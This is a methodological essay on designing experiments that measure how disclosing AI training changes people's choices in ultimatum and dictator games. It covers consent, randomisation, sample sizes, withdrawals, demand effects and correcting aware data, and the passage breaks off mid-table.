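1. Recruit everyone with the same advertisement, which describes a study of decisions about money. Mentioning AI training here would inform all three groups. It might not put many people off, though. Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg, in *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, tested 864 hypothetical study designs and found that model training did not reduce willingness to take part.
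2. Ask everyone for the same general consent. The form explains that the researchers will hold back some details until the end, and that participants can then withdraw their answers. Boter, van Delden and colleagues (2003), in *Modified informed consent procedure*, proposed such "consent to postponed information" for medical trials in which patients know what treatment they are getting and have to judge its effects themselves.
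3. Assign each person at random to full, general or delayed disclosure, but only after they consent. Save the assignment under their account on the recruitment platform, so that reloading the page cannot change it.
4. Show the message for that group. The three messages have a similar length and layout, and people in the delayed group read something true that has nothing to do with data, such as how long the rounds usually take. No group sees an extra picture or reminder during the game.
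5. Record the 20 choices, with the same payments and screens for everyone.
6. Check what people understood. An open question asks how they think the researchers will use their answers, and a second question asks them to pick out what they read from a list.
7. Disclose the training use in full to everyone, including people who have already read about it.
8. Offer everyone the chance to withdraw, with the same pay whatever they decide. Ask separately whether the researchers may train the AI on their choices and whether they may keep the choices for comparing the groups. Someone who objects to the AI may not object to the comparison, and losing that person from both could bias the results.
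9. Exclude withdrawn choices before training begins. Wait for a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, in case people change their minds. Removing a person's influence from a finished model usually means training it again.

The comprehension check comes after the choices because its questions would reveal the AI training. Cullen and colleagues faced the same problem when they wanted opinions on policies for work data, so they asked only people who had seen the fuller video. Describing the policies to the control group would have informed it.

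In the Frankfurt experiment, participants answered control questions before their first choice. This ensures that people know about the training but draws more attention to it than an ordinary notice would. Without such a check, many people may never take in the message. In the first experiment of *Opting In?*, Treiman and colleagues gave some participants the option to read how their data would train an AI for future participants, but most chose not to. Those who agreed to the training without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about it, while those who read the information rejected more unfair offers.

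A longer message may not help. In the second experiment, detailed notices led to about the same reading times and changes in behavior as brief ones. Researchers who want people to absorb the message could show one plain sentence on its own screen for several seconds before the participant can continue.

Researchers should also expect withdrawals to differ between groups. Cullen and colleagues asked participants whether they would let their answers train an AI that fills in surveys, and people who had seen the fuller video were less willing. In the design described here, everyone receives the full facts before deciding whether to withdraw, but people who were told at the start have had longer to think about them.

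The number of participants depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. If two groups differ by d standard deviations, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about

n = 15.7 / d²

people in each group. For a difference of 0.36, as in the first ultimatum experiment, n is about 120. If general disclosure had half that effect, detecting it would take about 480 people per group. A study that can afford only 120 should probably drop general disclosure and compare the two extremes.

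### Letting chance decide whose choices train the AI

Researchers can also randomize the training use itself. A computer selects the participants whose choices will train the AI, and the researchers tell them. The others read nothing about training because no AI will learn from their choices. The ultimatum experiments seem to use this design, since Treiman and colleagues explain that control participants saw no webcam because their responses were not training an AI.

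The statistician Marvin Zelen proposed a related design for clinical trials in 1979. Doctors assign patients at random before seeking their consent. Patients assigned to standard treatment receive it without being asked, while doctors describe the new treatment to the others and ask whether they want it. Anyone who refuses gets the standard treatment, but the analysis still counts them in their assigned group. Otherwise, refusals would make the groups different, as may have happened in the trial of cancer pain.

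In a more recent proposal, *Just-in-time consent*, only patients assigned to the experimental treatment have a second consent discussion about it, which should spare the others some anxiety and confusion. Real trials have taken a similar approach. *Why we didn't ask patients for their consent* (Dennis, 1997) describes one that tested a family care worker for people who had had a stroke. The researchers asked patients to consent to follow-up but not to randomization, partly because they expected no harm and patients could refuse to see the worker. Participants in a study of AI training would know more, since they agree to take part in an experiment before they are randomly assigned to a group.

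Randomized use is good for measuring the awareness effect, but its drawback is that only aware choices can train the AI. If researchers later added the control group's choices to the training data, they would be training on those choices without having told the people who made them.

It also leaves a lot of data unused, though researchers can limit this by assigning more people to the training group. If a share r of participants goes into that group, the study needs

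1 / (4r(1 − r))

times as many people as an even split would for the same precision. With r at 80%, that is about 1.56 times as many. A study that needed 242 people with an even split would need about 378, but roughly 302 of them would supply training data instead of 121.

### Telling people different chances of training

Another possibility is to tell each participant a chance that the AI will learn from their choices and then hold a lottery with those odds. Everyone hears the truth about the training, and nobody has to wait for it. The researchers estimate unaware choices by fitting a line,

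average choice = a + bp,

where p is the stated chance. The line reaches a when p is zero, so a is the estimated average unaware choice and b is the estimated awareness effect.

Whether this works depends on how people respond to the odds. The table shows two hypothetical patterns in the lowest offer, out of $10, that responders would accept. In both, the true average among unaware responders is $2.50.

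| Stated chance | People respond to the odds | People respond mostly to the mention of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $3.25 | $3.25 |
| 60% | $2.95 | $3.20 |
| 20% | $2.65 | $3.15 |
| 0%, by extrapolation | $2.50 | $3.13 |

In the middle column, the line gives the right answer, with an awareness effect of 75 cents. In the right-hand column, the estimated effect is only about 12 cents, because most of the change happens between no mention of AI and a small chance of training, where the researchers have no data.

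Experiments on voting show that such a jump can happen. Carson, Groves and List (2014), in *Consequentiality*, varied the chance that a vote would be binding. People voted much the same way at every chance above zero, but differently when the vote could not count. This makes sense for a vote, because a lower chance of being binding shrinks the benefits and costs of voting yes in the same proportion, so the better option stays the same.

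In an allocation game, a lower chance of training reduces a person's influence on the AI but not the money they give up now. Someone who must give up 34 points to make a generous choice, and who values teaching the AI generosity at 50 points, should do so only if the chance of training is above 34/50, or 68%. People who want to teach the AI should therefore respond to the odds. But in the ultimatum experiments, whom the AI would affect made little difference, which suggests that the mention of training may matter more than its consequences. If so, extrapolation could miss most of the effect.

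A study could detect any jump by including a group that hears nothing about AI and whose choices will not train one. Telling these people that their chance is 0% would not work, because it would bring up the subject. With this group, the study can measure the awareness effect directly and no longer needs the extrapolation. The different odds would then be most useful for finding out why people change their choices.

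### Telling people partway through

Researchers can also observe the same people before and after disclosure. Everyone completes a block of choices without hearing about AI training, and researchers then tell a randomly chosen group about it before a second block. The rest show how much choices change through practice, boredom or the break between blocks.

Suppose both groups reject 40% of unfair offers in the first block. In the second block, the informed group rejects 60% and the never-told group rejects 45%. The informed group's rate rose by 20 percentage points, but it would probably have risen by 5 points without disclosure, so the estimated effect of disclosure is 15 points.

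The music experiment had this structure. After the warm-up, participants who received no new information about the algorithm again read instructions to behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora. Without this message, the groups would also have differed in whether they got a message during the break. Participants who received new information were 16 to 23 percentage points more likely than the others to say they had probably or definitely changed their behavior between sessions.

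Measuring people twice also makes the estimate more precise, because some people reject far more offers than others whatever they read. If the correlation between someone's choices in the two blocks is ρ, adjusting for the first block multiplies the number of participants needed by about 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.7 cuts the number roughly in half.

This adjustment is safe only if participants finish the first block before they receive the information. Cen and colleagues did not adjust for warm-up behavior when measuring the effect of promised recommendations, because the promise came before the warm-up and could already have changed that behavior.

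The order of the blocks cannot be reversed, because people in the ultimatum experiments kept rejecting unfair offers after the training had ended. If the AI learns from choices people made before they knew about the training, researchers still need to tell those people about it afterward and let them withdraw.

### Separating awareness from consequences

A message about AI training usually contains two pieces of information, that an AI will learn from the participant and that the participant's choices will affect other people. A *factorial design* varies two such features independently, so that every combination occurs. *The placebo effect, sleep difficulty, and side effects* (2015) reports a medical example with 91 students who had trouble sleeping. Some received a warning about a side effect and some did not, and within each group some took a placebo for a week while others had no treatment.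 The researchers could then separate the effect of the warning from the effect of taking a pill.

Independently varying whether people are told about training and whether it happens would not work. Researchers would have to lie to some participants by telling them about training that never takes place. Varying the training itself would also reveal nothing, because training happens after people choose and can influence their choices only through what they expect.

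Researchers can independently vary whether an AI is involved and whether participants' choices affect other people, which gives four groups. Each message below has to be true, so the researchers must actually use each group's choices in the way its message describes.

| | No effect on other people | Effect on other people |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | No message about later use | "We will use the average of your group's choices to divide money between future participants." |
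| AI | "Your choices will train an AI that no participant will meet." | "Your choices will train an AI that will divide money between future participants." |

Treiman and colleagues have tested both AI messages and a group without a message, though in separate experiments and with the ultimatum game. Their experiments lack a group whose choices affect strangers without an AI. If that group behaved like the one that trains an AI for future participants, the awareness effect would come from knowing that one's choices set a rule for others and would have little to do with AI.

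Testing whether the two features strengthen each other takes many participants. Let A and B be the averages in the top row of the table, from left to right, and C and D those in the bottom row. The AI's effect is C − A when nobody else is affected and D − B when others are. The difference between these effects, (D − B) − (C − A), is called the *interaction*. Its standard error is twice that of the AI's average effect, so detecting an interaction as large as that effect takes four times as many participants. The music experiment by Cen and colleagues found no clear interaction, but this is weak evidence that none exists, partly because each of the six groups had only about 110 people.

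### Leaks between participants

All of these comparisons become less reliable if uninformed participants find out about the training. In the 2023 ultimatum experiments, a few people reloaded the page, were reassigned and saw both versions. Treiman and colleagues excluded four of 217 participants for this reason in the first experiment and three of 339 in the second.

Conversations between participants are harder to detect. Delayed disclosure makes them more likely to affect the results, because someone who finishes on Monday has learned about the AI training and can tell a friend who takes part on Tuesday. Researchers can reduce this risk by running all the sessions within a few hours or by waiting until everyone has finished to disclose the training. But the longer they wait, the fewer people they will reach with the offer to withdraw.

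If a share q of the uninformed group finds out about the AI training and then behaves like the informed group, the measured difference shrinks to 1 − q times the true effect. With 10% finding out, an effect of 75 cents would appear as 67.5 cents. The comprehension check gives a rough estimate of q, although some people who answer correctly will only have guessed.

When participants know each other, researchers can assign whole classrooms, workplaces or laboratory sessions to the same message. Statisticians call this *cluster randomization*. It requires more people because members of a cluster tend to resemble each other. With m people in each cluster and a correlation of c between members' choices, the number of participants needed rises by a factor of

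1 + (m − 1)c.

For sessions of 20 people and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95. The earlier example would then need about 235 people per group instead of 120, which means 12 sessions per group.

Leaks also increase the number of participants needed, by a factor of 1/(1 − q)², because a smaller difference is harder to detect. At 10%, the factor is 1.23, and leaks would have to reach about 28% to require as many extra participants as clustering does in this example. But clustering can prevent most of the bias from leaks, which extra participants cannot remove. Assigning individuals is probably good enough for strangers who take part online within a few hours, but clusters are safer in a school or an office, where one person can tell the whole room.

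## What does the difference between the groups measure?

The difference between randomly assigned groups measures the effect of giving people a message about AI training. This effect can be much smaller than the effect of knowing about the training, because many people skip the message. The difference can also be misleading if some participants withdraw their choices afterward. It also includes any change people make to please the researchers.

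### Consent, awareness and reading

Asking people to let an AI learn from their behavior can change the data an organization collects. The people who agree may differ from those who refuse. Those who agree may also behave differently because they know they are training an AI, or only once they have read how the training works. In *Opting In?*, Treiman and colleagues ran two ultimatum game experiments to separate these possibilities.

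In the first experiment, most people opted into the training. But only those who also chose to read how the AI would use their answers rejected more unfair offers than people who didn't know about the training. In the second experiment, brief and detailed notices had similar effects.

Treiman and colleagues conclude that telling people about AI training changes the data only when people engage with the information. This is plausible, but comparing readers with non-readers can't establish it, because participants chose whether to read. People who choose to read about how an AI will treat strangers may already care more about fairness, and might have rejected more unfair offers without reading anything.

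The result also fits poorly with the team's earlier work. In the 2023 experiments, Treiman and colleagues did not explain how the AI would learn, yet the informed groups rejected more unfair offers. Those participants saw the words "Offer used to train AI" on every round, which made the training hard to forget, whereas someone who agrees to it once, before the game starts, may soon stop thinking about it. The earlier comparison also included everyone who got the message, whereas the people who opted in without reading had passed up a chance to learn more and were perhaps the least interested in what the AI would do.

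### The assignment effect and the reader effect

Researchers can compare everyone who got the notice with everyone who did not, and then adjust for the share who read it. This avoids comparing readers with non-readers.

The *assignment effect* is the average difference between groups assigned to different disclosures, whether or not their members read or understood them. The *reader effect* is the average awareness effect among people who read and understand the disclosure when researchers give it to them. Statisticians usually call these the intention-to-treat effect and the complier average causal effect.

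Suppose that people who do not know about the training accept 50% of unfair offers. Researchers give another group a notice, which 30% of them read, and the readers accept 35%. If the notice changes nothing for the other 70%, and they accept 50% like everyone else, the informed group as a whole accepts

0.3 × 35% + 0.7 × 50% = 45.5%.

The assignment effect is a fall of 4.5 percentage points. Only 30% of the group produced it, so the average fall among those people must have been 4.5 / 0.3 = 15 points. In general,

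reader effect = assignment effect / difference in reading rates,

where the difference in reading rates is the share of the informed group that knows about the training minus the share of the uninformed group that knows anyway.

In this example, comparing the readers' 35% with the uninformed group's 50% would have given the same answer, but only because the readers were typical people before they read. The table adds two cases in which they were not. In all three cases, the uninformed group accepts 50% of unfair offers and the readers accept 35%.

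| | Readers are typical | Readers are somewhat stricter | Readers are much stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' acceptance, had they not known | 50% | 43% | 35% |
| Readers' acceptance after reading | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Non-readers' acceptance | 50% | 53% | 56.4% |
| Informed group's acceptance | 45.5% | 47.6% | 50% |
| Assignment effect | 4.5 points | 2.4 points | 0 |
| Reader effect | 15 points | 8 points | 0 |

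The ratio gives the true effect in every column. Comparing readers with the uninformed group always gives a gap of 15 points, even in the right-hand column, where reading has no effect. Comparing readers with non-readers is worse, because that gap grows from 15 to 21 points as the true effect shrinks to zero.

The non-readers in *Opting In?* resembled uninformed people, which fits the left-hand column best. But non-readers' acceptance rises by only about three points from one column to the next, and detecting a difference that small requires a large sample.

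Dividing by the share of readers assumes that the notice doesn't affect non-readers' choices. But someone who skips the details may still notice the word "AI". If this lowered non-readers' acceptance rate for unfair offers by two percentage points, the assignment effect in the left-hand column would rise from 4.5 to 5.9 points, and dividing by 0.3 would give 19.7 instead of 15. The error grows as the share of readers falls, because non-readers then contribute more to the difference and the divisor is smaller.

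Some people in the uninformed group may work out that an AI will learn from their choices. If 5% do, and they would also have read the notice, the researchers should divide by 0.25 instead of 0.3. This also corrects for informed participants telling uninformed ones, provided that the researchers can measure how many people found out. The correction assumes that nobody who would have stayed unaware after receiving a notice becomes suspicious because there isn't one. That seems safe for most people, although someone who expects a privacy notice and sees none might wonder why.

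Researchers also have to decide what counts as reading. Suppose that 30% of people open the notice, but half of those understand none of it. The average effect on people who open it is still 15 points, but that averages an effect of 30 points on those who understood it and no effect on the rest. A study that records clicks could therefore report a very different effect on readers than a study that tests understanding, even if participants made the same choices in both.

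The reader effect applies to people who read this notice when they get the chance. It doesn't measure the effect on the other 70%, who might care less about what an AI learns and might not change their choices even if someone made them read the notice. For an organization that plans to use the same notice with similar people, the assignment effect is more useful because it already accounts for people who skip the text. The reader effect comes closer to measuring the effect of knowing about the training.

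An organization that has to inform everyone can still estimate the effect of reading a notice by randomly assigning people to one of two notices, one of which more people will read. Suppose that 30% read a sentence on a linked page, while 80% read the same sentence when it fills the screen. With the numbers above, the groups would accept 45.5% and 38% of unfair offers. Dividing this 7.5-point difference by the 50-point difference in reading rates again gives an effect of 15 points. The estimate applies only to people who would read the full-screen notice but skip the linked one, and it assumes that a full-screen notice does not influence people just by looking important.

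The two notices in the second *Opting In?* experiment can't be used for this. Participants spent similar amounts of time on both, so there is no clear difference in reading to compare with the difference in choices.

### Why low readership requires so many participants

To compare two percentages, researchers can use the formula

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where n is the number of people per group and p₁ and p₂ are the expected acceptance rates. The figure 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, which correspond to the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The difference between the rates appears squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

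The table applies the formula to the example in which readers are typical.

| Share who read the notice | Assignment effect | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 points | 167 |
| 60% | 9 points | 477 |
| 30% | 4.5 points | about 1,930 |
| 10% | 1.5 points | about 17,400 |

Participants in the 2023 experiments earned 85 cents each in basic pay. At that rate, the two groups would cost about $280 if everyone read the notice and about $3,300 if 30% did, before bonuses and fees.

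The formula assumes one answer per person, but in practice each participant responds to many offers. The extra answers make the averages more precise, though not in proportion to their number, because someone who rejects one unfair offer will probably reject the next. If each person answers 12 unfair offers and the correlation between any two of their answers is 0.5, the study needs about 54% as many people as the formula gives, or about 90 per group if everyone reads the disclosure and about 1,050 if 30% do.

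Measuring an effect precisely takes more data than detecting it. With one answer from each of 1,930 people per group, an estimated assignment effect of 4.5 points would have a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4 to 7.6 points. Dividing by 0.3 gives an interval of about 5 to 25 points for the reader effect. The researchers could be fairly confident that reading the notice had an effect, but not whether that effect was small or large.

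Comparing non-readers with the uninformed group could help check whether readers were unusual from the start, but it would require large samples. By the same formula, if non-readers accepted 56.4% of unfair offers and the uninformed group accepted 50%, detecting the difference would take about 940 people in each group. If non-readers accepted 53%, it would take about 4,350 in each.

### Can researchers get more people to take in the notice?

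Raising readership from 30% to 60% would cut the required sample by three quarters, so it helps to know what makes people read. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) asked 293 parents to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app. All the parents had to scroll to the end of the same privacy policy, but the researchers randomly varied its layout. The parents then answered six questions without looking back at the policy, and needed five correct answers to pass.

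| Layout of the policy | Parents | Passed at the first attempt | Found the process a burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 46 | 17% | 17% |
| Highlights | 47 | 19% | 19% |
| Highlights and simple explanations | 48 | 21% | 41% |
| Plain text, then illustrated slides | 48 | 42% | 31% |
| Highlights, one section per page | 49 | 31% | 25% |
| Highlights and simple explanations, one section per page | 55 | 15% | 44% |

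Parents had to spend at least five seconds on each page of the last two layouts and on each slide. The most parents passed with the slides, perhaps because they encountered the main points twice. But after Ma and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, no layout did significantly better than plain text. With about 50 parents per layout, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement.

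Adding explanations did not clearly help. Among parents who saw one section per page, 31% passed without the explanations and 15% with them, although this difference could be due to chance. This is consistent with *Opting In?*, where more detail did not lead to more reading.

Parents who failed after seeing explanations or slides had to review the material and take the quiz again, which probably added to the burden they reported. Two thirds of them improved their scores, but only 29 of 113 passed. Even with the slides, which did best overall, 22 of 48 parents had not passed after their last attempt.

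The experiment also shows why researchers should not rely on people's own reports of their understanding. In the plain-text group, half the parents spent ten seconds or less on the policy and 17% passed the quiz, but about 82% said they understood the terms. Agreement did not depend on understanding either. In the three layouts where parents could consent regardless of their quiz score, 97% of both those who passed and those who failed consented.

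A sentence about AI training should be easier to take in than a whole privacy policy. The parents' results ranged from 32% correct on the hardest question to 78% on the easiest. A researcher who needs people to absorb only one fact might therefore do much better than a 42% pass rate suggests. It would make sense to try several formats on a small number of people before choosing the main study's sample size.

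Dropping people from only the informed group when they fail a comprehension check is a bad way to raise readership. In the middle column of the earlier example, the remaining readers would accept 35% of unfair offers and the uninformed group 50%, giving an estimate of 15 points when the true effect on readers is 8. Researchers who want only attentive participants should test everyone's attention on something unrelated to AI before assigning the groups.

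### What happens when participants withdraw their choices?

Delayed disclosure creates another problem, because the people who withdraw may differ from those who stay. Someone who accepted every offer might be happy to leave their choices in the data, while someone who rejected most of them might worry about what the AI would learn. These withdrawals can make the groups less comparable, even though people were assigned to them at random.

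Suppose that everyone in the full-disclosure group reads the notice, and that together they accept 35% of unfair offers. In the delayed-disclosure group, 10% withdraw and the other 90% accept 50%. If x is the acceptance rate among those who withdrew, the rate for the whole group is

0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × x.

The acceptance rate would be 45% if the people who withdrew would have rejected everything and 55% if they would have accepted everything. The effect appears to be 15 points but could be anywhere from 10 to 20. Recruiting more people would not narrow this range, because it comes from missing choices, not chance.

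Withdrawals are a bigger problem when few people read the notice. With 30% readership, the assignment effect was 4.5 points. The same withdrawals would widen that to a range of −0.5 to 9.5 points, so the researchers could no longer be sure that the notice reduced acceptance. Dividing by 0.3 would put the reader effect between about −2 and 32 points, a range too wide to be very useful.

Few people accept everything or reject everything, so these limits are conservative. If the researchers could justify assuming that people who withdrew had accepted between 30% and 70% of unfair offers, the true rate for the delayed group would lie between 48% and 52%. They should choose these narrower limits before seeing the results, because otherwise they might be tempted to pick a range that keeps the effect above zero.

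People who refuse AI training at the outset can bias the data in the same way. If 10% refuse, and they would have accepted 20 percentage points fewer unfair offers than the rest, the acceptance rate among those who agree is two points too high. Most participants in *Opting In?* agreed to the training, which limits this bias but does not remove it.

Suppose that 4% of the full-disclosure group withdraw and 35% of the rest accept, while 10% of the delayed-disclosure group withdraw and 50% of the rest accept. If nothing is known about the missing choices, the effect could be anywhere from 7.4 to 21.4 percentage points. A method that the economist David Lee proposed in 2009 can give tighter bounds.

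Lee's method estimates the effect only for people who would leave their choices in the study under either disclosure. It assumes that anyone who stays after delayed disclosure would also have stayed after full disclosure. For every 90 people who remain in the delayed group, 96 remain in the full-disclosure group. Under this assumption, the extra six would have withdrawn if they had learned about the training later.

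The researchers don't know who those six are, so they consider the two extremes. Without the six, the acceptance rate is 30.7% if all of them accepted and 37.3% if all of them rejected. The effect for people who would stay either way is therefore between 12.7 and 19.3 points, a range about half as wide as before.

Lee's bounds are narrower than the simple ones because both groups lose people at fairly similar rates. If only the delayed group lost people, and each person gave a single yes-or-no answer, Lee's bounds would be no narrower.

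The assumption about direction may also be wrong. People who hear about the training only at the end may feel misled and leave. Hearing early can also discourage people. Cullen and colleagues found that people who had seen the fuller video about AI training at work were less willing to let an AI learn from their survey answers. If some participants would leave only after early disclosure and others only after late disclosure, Lee's bounds may miss the true effect.

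Asking separately for permission to train the AI and permission to compare the groups avoids much of this problem, although some choices will still be missing from the training data.

### How much could a wish to please the researchers explain?

Even if no one withdraws, some of the difference between groups could come from participants trying to do what they think the researchers want. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2019) introduced a way to put limits on this effect. Researchers tell some participants that they expect people to give more than usual, and tell others that they expect people to give less.

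The reasoning is that an ordinary study contains only hints about what the researchers hope to find. If those hints influence people less than an open statement does, and people tend to go along with researchers' wishes instead of defying them, the average choice without any hints lies between the two groups' averages.

de Quidt and colleagues tried this with about 19,000 people and 11 standard tasks, including the dictator game and both roles in the ultimatum game. Stating an expectation produced an average gap of 0.13 standard deviations between people who heard "more" and people who heard "less". In most tasks the gap was not statistically significant. The researchers also tried a direct request, telling people that they would be doing the researchers a favor by choosing more or less than usual. The average gap was then 0.6 standard deviations, and it ranged from 0.23 to 1.06 depending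 on the task.

A study of AI training could use the same method with four groups. Half of the informed participants and half of the uninformed ones would read that the researchers expect people to accept more unfair offers than usual, and the rest would read that they expect people to accept fewer. Suppose the acceptance rates are as follows:

| | Researchers expect fewer acceptances | Researchers expect more acceptances |
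|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 49% | 51% |
| Informed | 33% | 37% |

The smallest awareness effect consistent with these results is 49 − 37 = 12 points, and the largest is 51 − 33 = 18 points. A wish to please the researchers could then change the size of the effect but could not account for all of it. When de Quidt and colleagues tested whether pay makes people work harder, the corresponding range was only about 11% as large as the effect of pay.

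These figures give a rough idea of how much demand could explain in the ultimatum experiments. In 2023, informed and uninformed participants differed by about 0.36 to 0.69 standard deviations on unfair offers. A gap of 0.13 would account for just over a third of the smallest difference, while a gap of 0.6 could account for most or all of any of them. The words "Offer used to train AI" contain no request, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide. But the reminder appeared on every round, and the 0.13 is an average over very different tasks, so only a test within the same experiment could show how much of the difference demand explains.

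Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, asked whether knowing a study's hypothesis changes its result. They repeated five published experiments with more than 12,000 people and randomly revealed the purpose to some of them. One experiment tested whether readers were more tolerant of a white supremacist rally when a news article about it emphasized free speech. If participants wanted to help the researchers, the emphasis should have had a larger effect on those who knew the purpose.

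On average, it did not, in this or the other experiments. Mummolo and Peterson even offered some participants money to answer as the researchers expected. This sometimes changed the results, but had no detectable effect across the experiments as a whole. Many of these questions were about opinions, and participants lose no money by reporting an opinion that suits the researcher. Someone who rejects an unfair offer does lose money, so people should be less likely to reject one merely to be helpful.

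The participants may not have been paying attention, however. Someone who skims the instructions won't notice what the researchers expect, just as they won't notice a sentence about AI training. The average response to a stated expectation is therefore also an assignment effect, and the response among people who noticed the expectation could be larger.

In a hypothetical dictator game, a message saying that the researchers expect generosity raises average giving by two cents out of a dollar, but only 40% of people take it in. If the message doesn't affect the rest, it raises giving among those who take it in by 2 / 0.4 = 5 cents on average. The average response can therefore be smaller than the response among people who notice what the researchers want.

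*How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review of this research by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with demand effects. For AI training, that mostly means describing the training without hinting at a right answer. For example, "Your choices will train an AI" hints at one less than "Help us build a fairer AI" does.

In these studies, telling participants what the researchers expect can also change their choices for reasons unrelated to pleasing the researchers. A participant who reads that people will probably reject more offers also learns something about how others will train the AI. They may then decide that the AI needs less teaching from them, or that they should reject more offers too. The method also does not bound the effects of feeling watched or wanting to look good.

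Whether demand counts as an error depends on how the researchers will use the estimate. If they want to know how the notice changes their own participants' choices, any wish to please is part of the answer, since it affects the choices that the AI will learn from. If they want to predict the effect of the same notice in a shop or a music service, they need to know how much of the difference came from a wish to help with research, because that wish is unlikely to carry over.

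## Can the measured effect be used to correct the data?

*Correction* means adjusting aware choices by an estimated awareness effect to approximate unaware choices. It can help if the awareness effect follows a simpler pattern than the preferences the AI has to learn, or if researchers are not allowed to train the AI on the unaware choices they have. Otherwise, researchers would do better to train on the unaware choices directly. This assumes that the AI should learn from unaware choices, which is a separate question.

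### Why correcting an average gains nothing

Suppose that informed people accept 35% of unfair offers and uninformed people accept 50%. The estimated effect is −15 percentage points, and subtracting it from the informed group's 35% gives 50%, which is simply the uninformed group's rate. In general,

aware mean − (aware mean − unaware mean) = unaware mean.

The aware choices cancel out, so anyone who wants the unaware average can take it from the uninformed group.

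Having a lot of data from aware people does not change this. Suppose a company has a million choices from people who knew about the training use, and it measures the effect of awareness in an experiment with 200 informed and 200 uninformed people. The corrected average then contains the chance error of both experimental groups, so its standard error is about 1.4 times that of the uninformed group's average. The company would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the million choices and using the uninformed group's average alone.

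Correction becomes worthwhile when the AI has many things to learn and awareness affects them all in the same way. Suppose the AI has to learn how often people accept each of 30 kinds of offer. For each kind, the researchers have answers from 1,000 aware people and 50 unaware people, with no one answering twice, and the acceptance rate is near 50%. An estimate from the 50 unaware answers alone has a standard error of about 7 points. But if awareness lowers every rate by the same amount, the researchers can use all 1,500 unaware answers to estimate that amount, and the corrected rates have a standard error of about 2 points.

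If the effect varies between kinds of offer, a single correction will be wrong for most of them. In this example, correction is better than using the unaware answers alone if the standard deviation of the effect across kinds is below about 7 points. With 500 unaware answers of each kind, that limit falls to about 1.5 points. So correction is most useful when unaware answers are scarce, which is also when it is hardest to check whether the effect is the same across kinds.

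The other reason to correct the data is that some people may let researchers compare their choices with other people's but not train an AI on them. Researchers can then train the AI on the informed group's choices and use the uninformed group's choices only to estimate the effect. This works best with a simple correction. A separate correction for each of the 30 kinds of offer would reproduce the uninformed group's 30 averages, so the AI would in effect be learning from choices it was not supposed to use.

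### Shifting averages and shifting odds

The simplest method is to subtract the average effect from every aware choice. Survey researchers have long faced a similar problem, because people answer some questions differently by telephone, online and face to face. Kolenikov and Kennedy, in *Mode Effect Analysis and Adjustment in a Split-Sample Mixed-Mode Web/CATI Survey*, call simple subtraction a "straw man". Subtraction requires that answers be on a continuous scale and that the same kinds of people respond in each way.

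Amounts of money are close enough to continuous that subtracting the effect works. If informed responders want at least $3.25 on average, and awareness adds 75 cents, the corrected average is $2.50. Yes-or-no choices are harder to correct this way. If aware people accept an offer 90% of the time, and awareness lowers acceptance by 15 points, adding those points back gives an impossible 105%.

Working with log-odds avoids this. If people accept an offer with probability p, the odds of acceptance are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The log-odds are 0 at 50% and ln(0.35 / 0.65) = −0.62 at 35%. Awareness therefore lowers the log-odds by 0.62, and the correction adds 0.62 back, which multiplies the odds by about 1.86. If aware people accept an offer 90% of the time, the odds are 9. The correction raises the odds to 16.7, which is an acceptance rate of about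 94%.

| Aware acceptance | After adding 15 points | After adding 0.62 to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 17% |
| 35% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 75% | 74% |
| 90% | 105% | 94% |

The log-odds correction keeps rates below 100%, but it could still be wrong. It assumes that awareness moves the rate most when people are divided and least when nearly everyone agrees. This seems reasonable, and it could explain why the first ultimatum experiment found a difference on unfair offers but not on fair ones. If 97% of uninformed people accept a fair offer, a log-odds shift of 0.62 lowers this to about 95%, a drop that a study with roughly 100 people per group would probably miss. But informed participants' answers in that experiment also depended more strongly on the size of the offer, which suggests that the shift was not constant.

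Developers usually train an AI on individual answers, not on acceptance rates. One approach is to train it on both groups' answers, with an extra variable for whether each person was informed, and set this variable to "uninformed" whenever the AI makes a prediction. This works only if the researchers are allowed to train on the uninformed group's answers.

If they may not, they can change some of the aware answers instead. Kolenikov and Kennedy treat a "yes" as a sign that the person's underlying willingness is above zero. Their method simulates a level of willingness that fits the actual answer, removes the estimated effect, and checks whether the result is above zero. If aware people accept 35% of offers and the corrected rate is 50%, every acceptance stays and 15 of every 65 refusals become acceptances. If aware people accepted 90% of offers, the same effect would change about 44% of refusals.

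The simulation picks at random which refusals to change, so the researchers repeat it. Kolenikov and Kennedy ran it 20 times. The result is a plausible set of the answers people would have given if they had been unaware, but it doesn't show which people would actually have accepted.

### Estimating preferences and the teaching motive separately

A more ambitious correction models why people choose as they do. In the utility function that Klockmann and colleagues used for the Frankfurt data, the dictator values a division at

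(1 − αs − βr) × own payoff + (αs + βr) × partner's payoff.

Here, s is 1 when the partner gets more and 0 otherwise, and r is 1 when the dictator gets more and 0 otherwise. So α is the weight on the partner's payoff when the dictator is behind, and β is the weight when the dictator is ahead. If U is the value of each option, the probability of choosing the generous one is

1 / (1 + exp(−σ(U(generous) − U(selfish)))),

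where a larger σ means that the person chooses the better option more consistently.

This model has no separate term for the teaching motive. If some of the Frankfurt dictators were generous in order to teach the algorithm generosity, the weights already include the effect of that motive.

To separate the two, researchers could replace β with β + λm, where m is 1 for informed people and 0 for uninformed people, and λ is the extra weight that comes with knowing about the training. They could do the same for α. This requires an uninformed group, because with informed people alone, β = 0.20 and λ = 0.15 predict exactly the same choices as β = 0.35 and λ = 0.

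The table applies these invented weights, with σ = 0.01, to two rounds in which the dictator is ahead whatever they choose. The dictator's payoff is listed first.

| Selfish option | Generous option | Generous choices, unaware | Generous choices, aware | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
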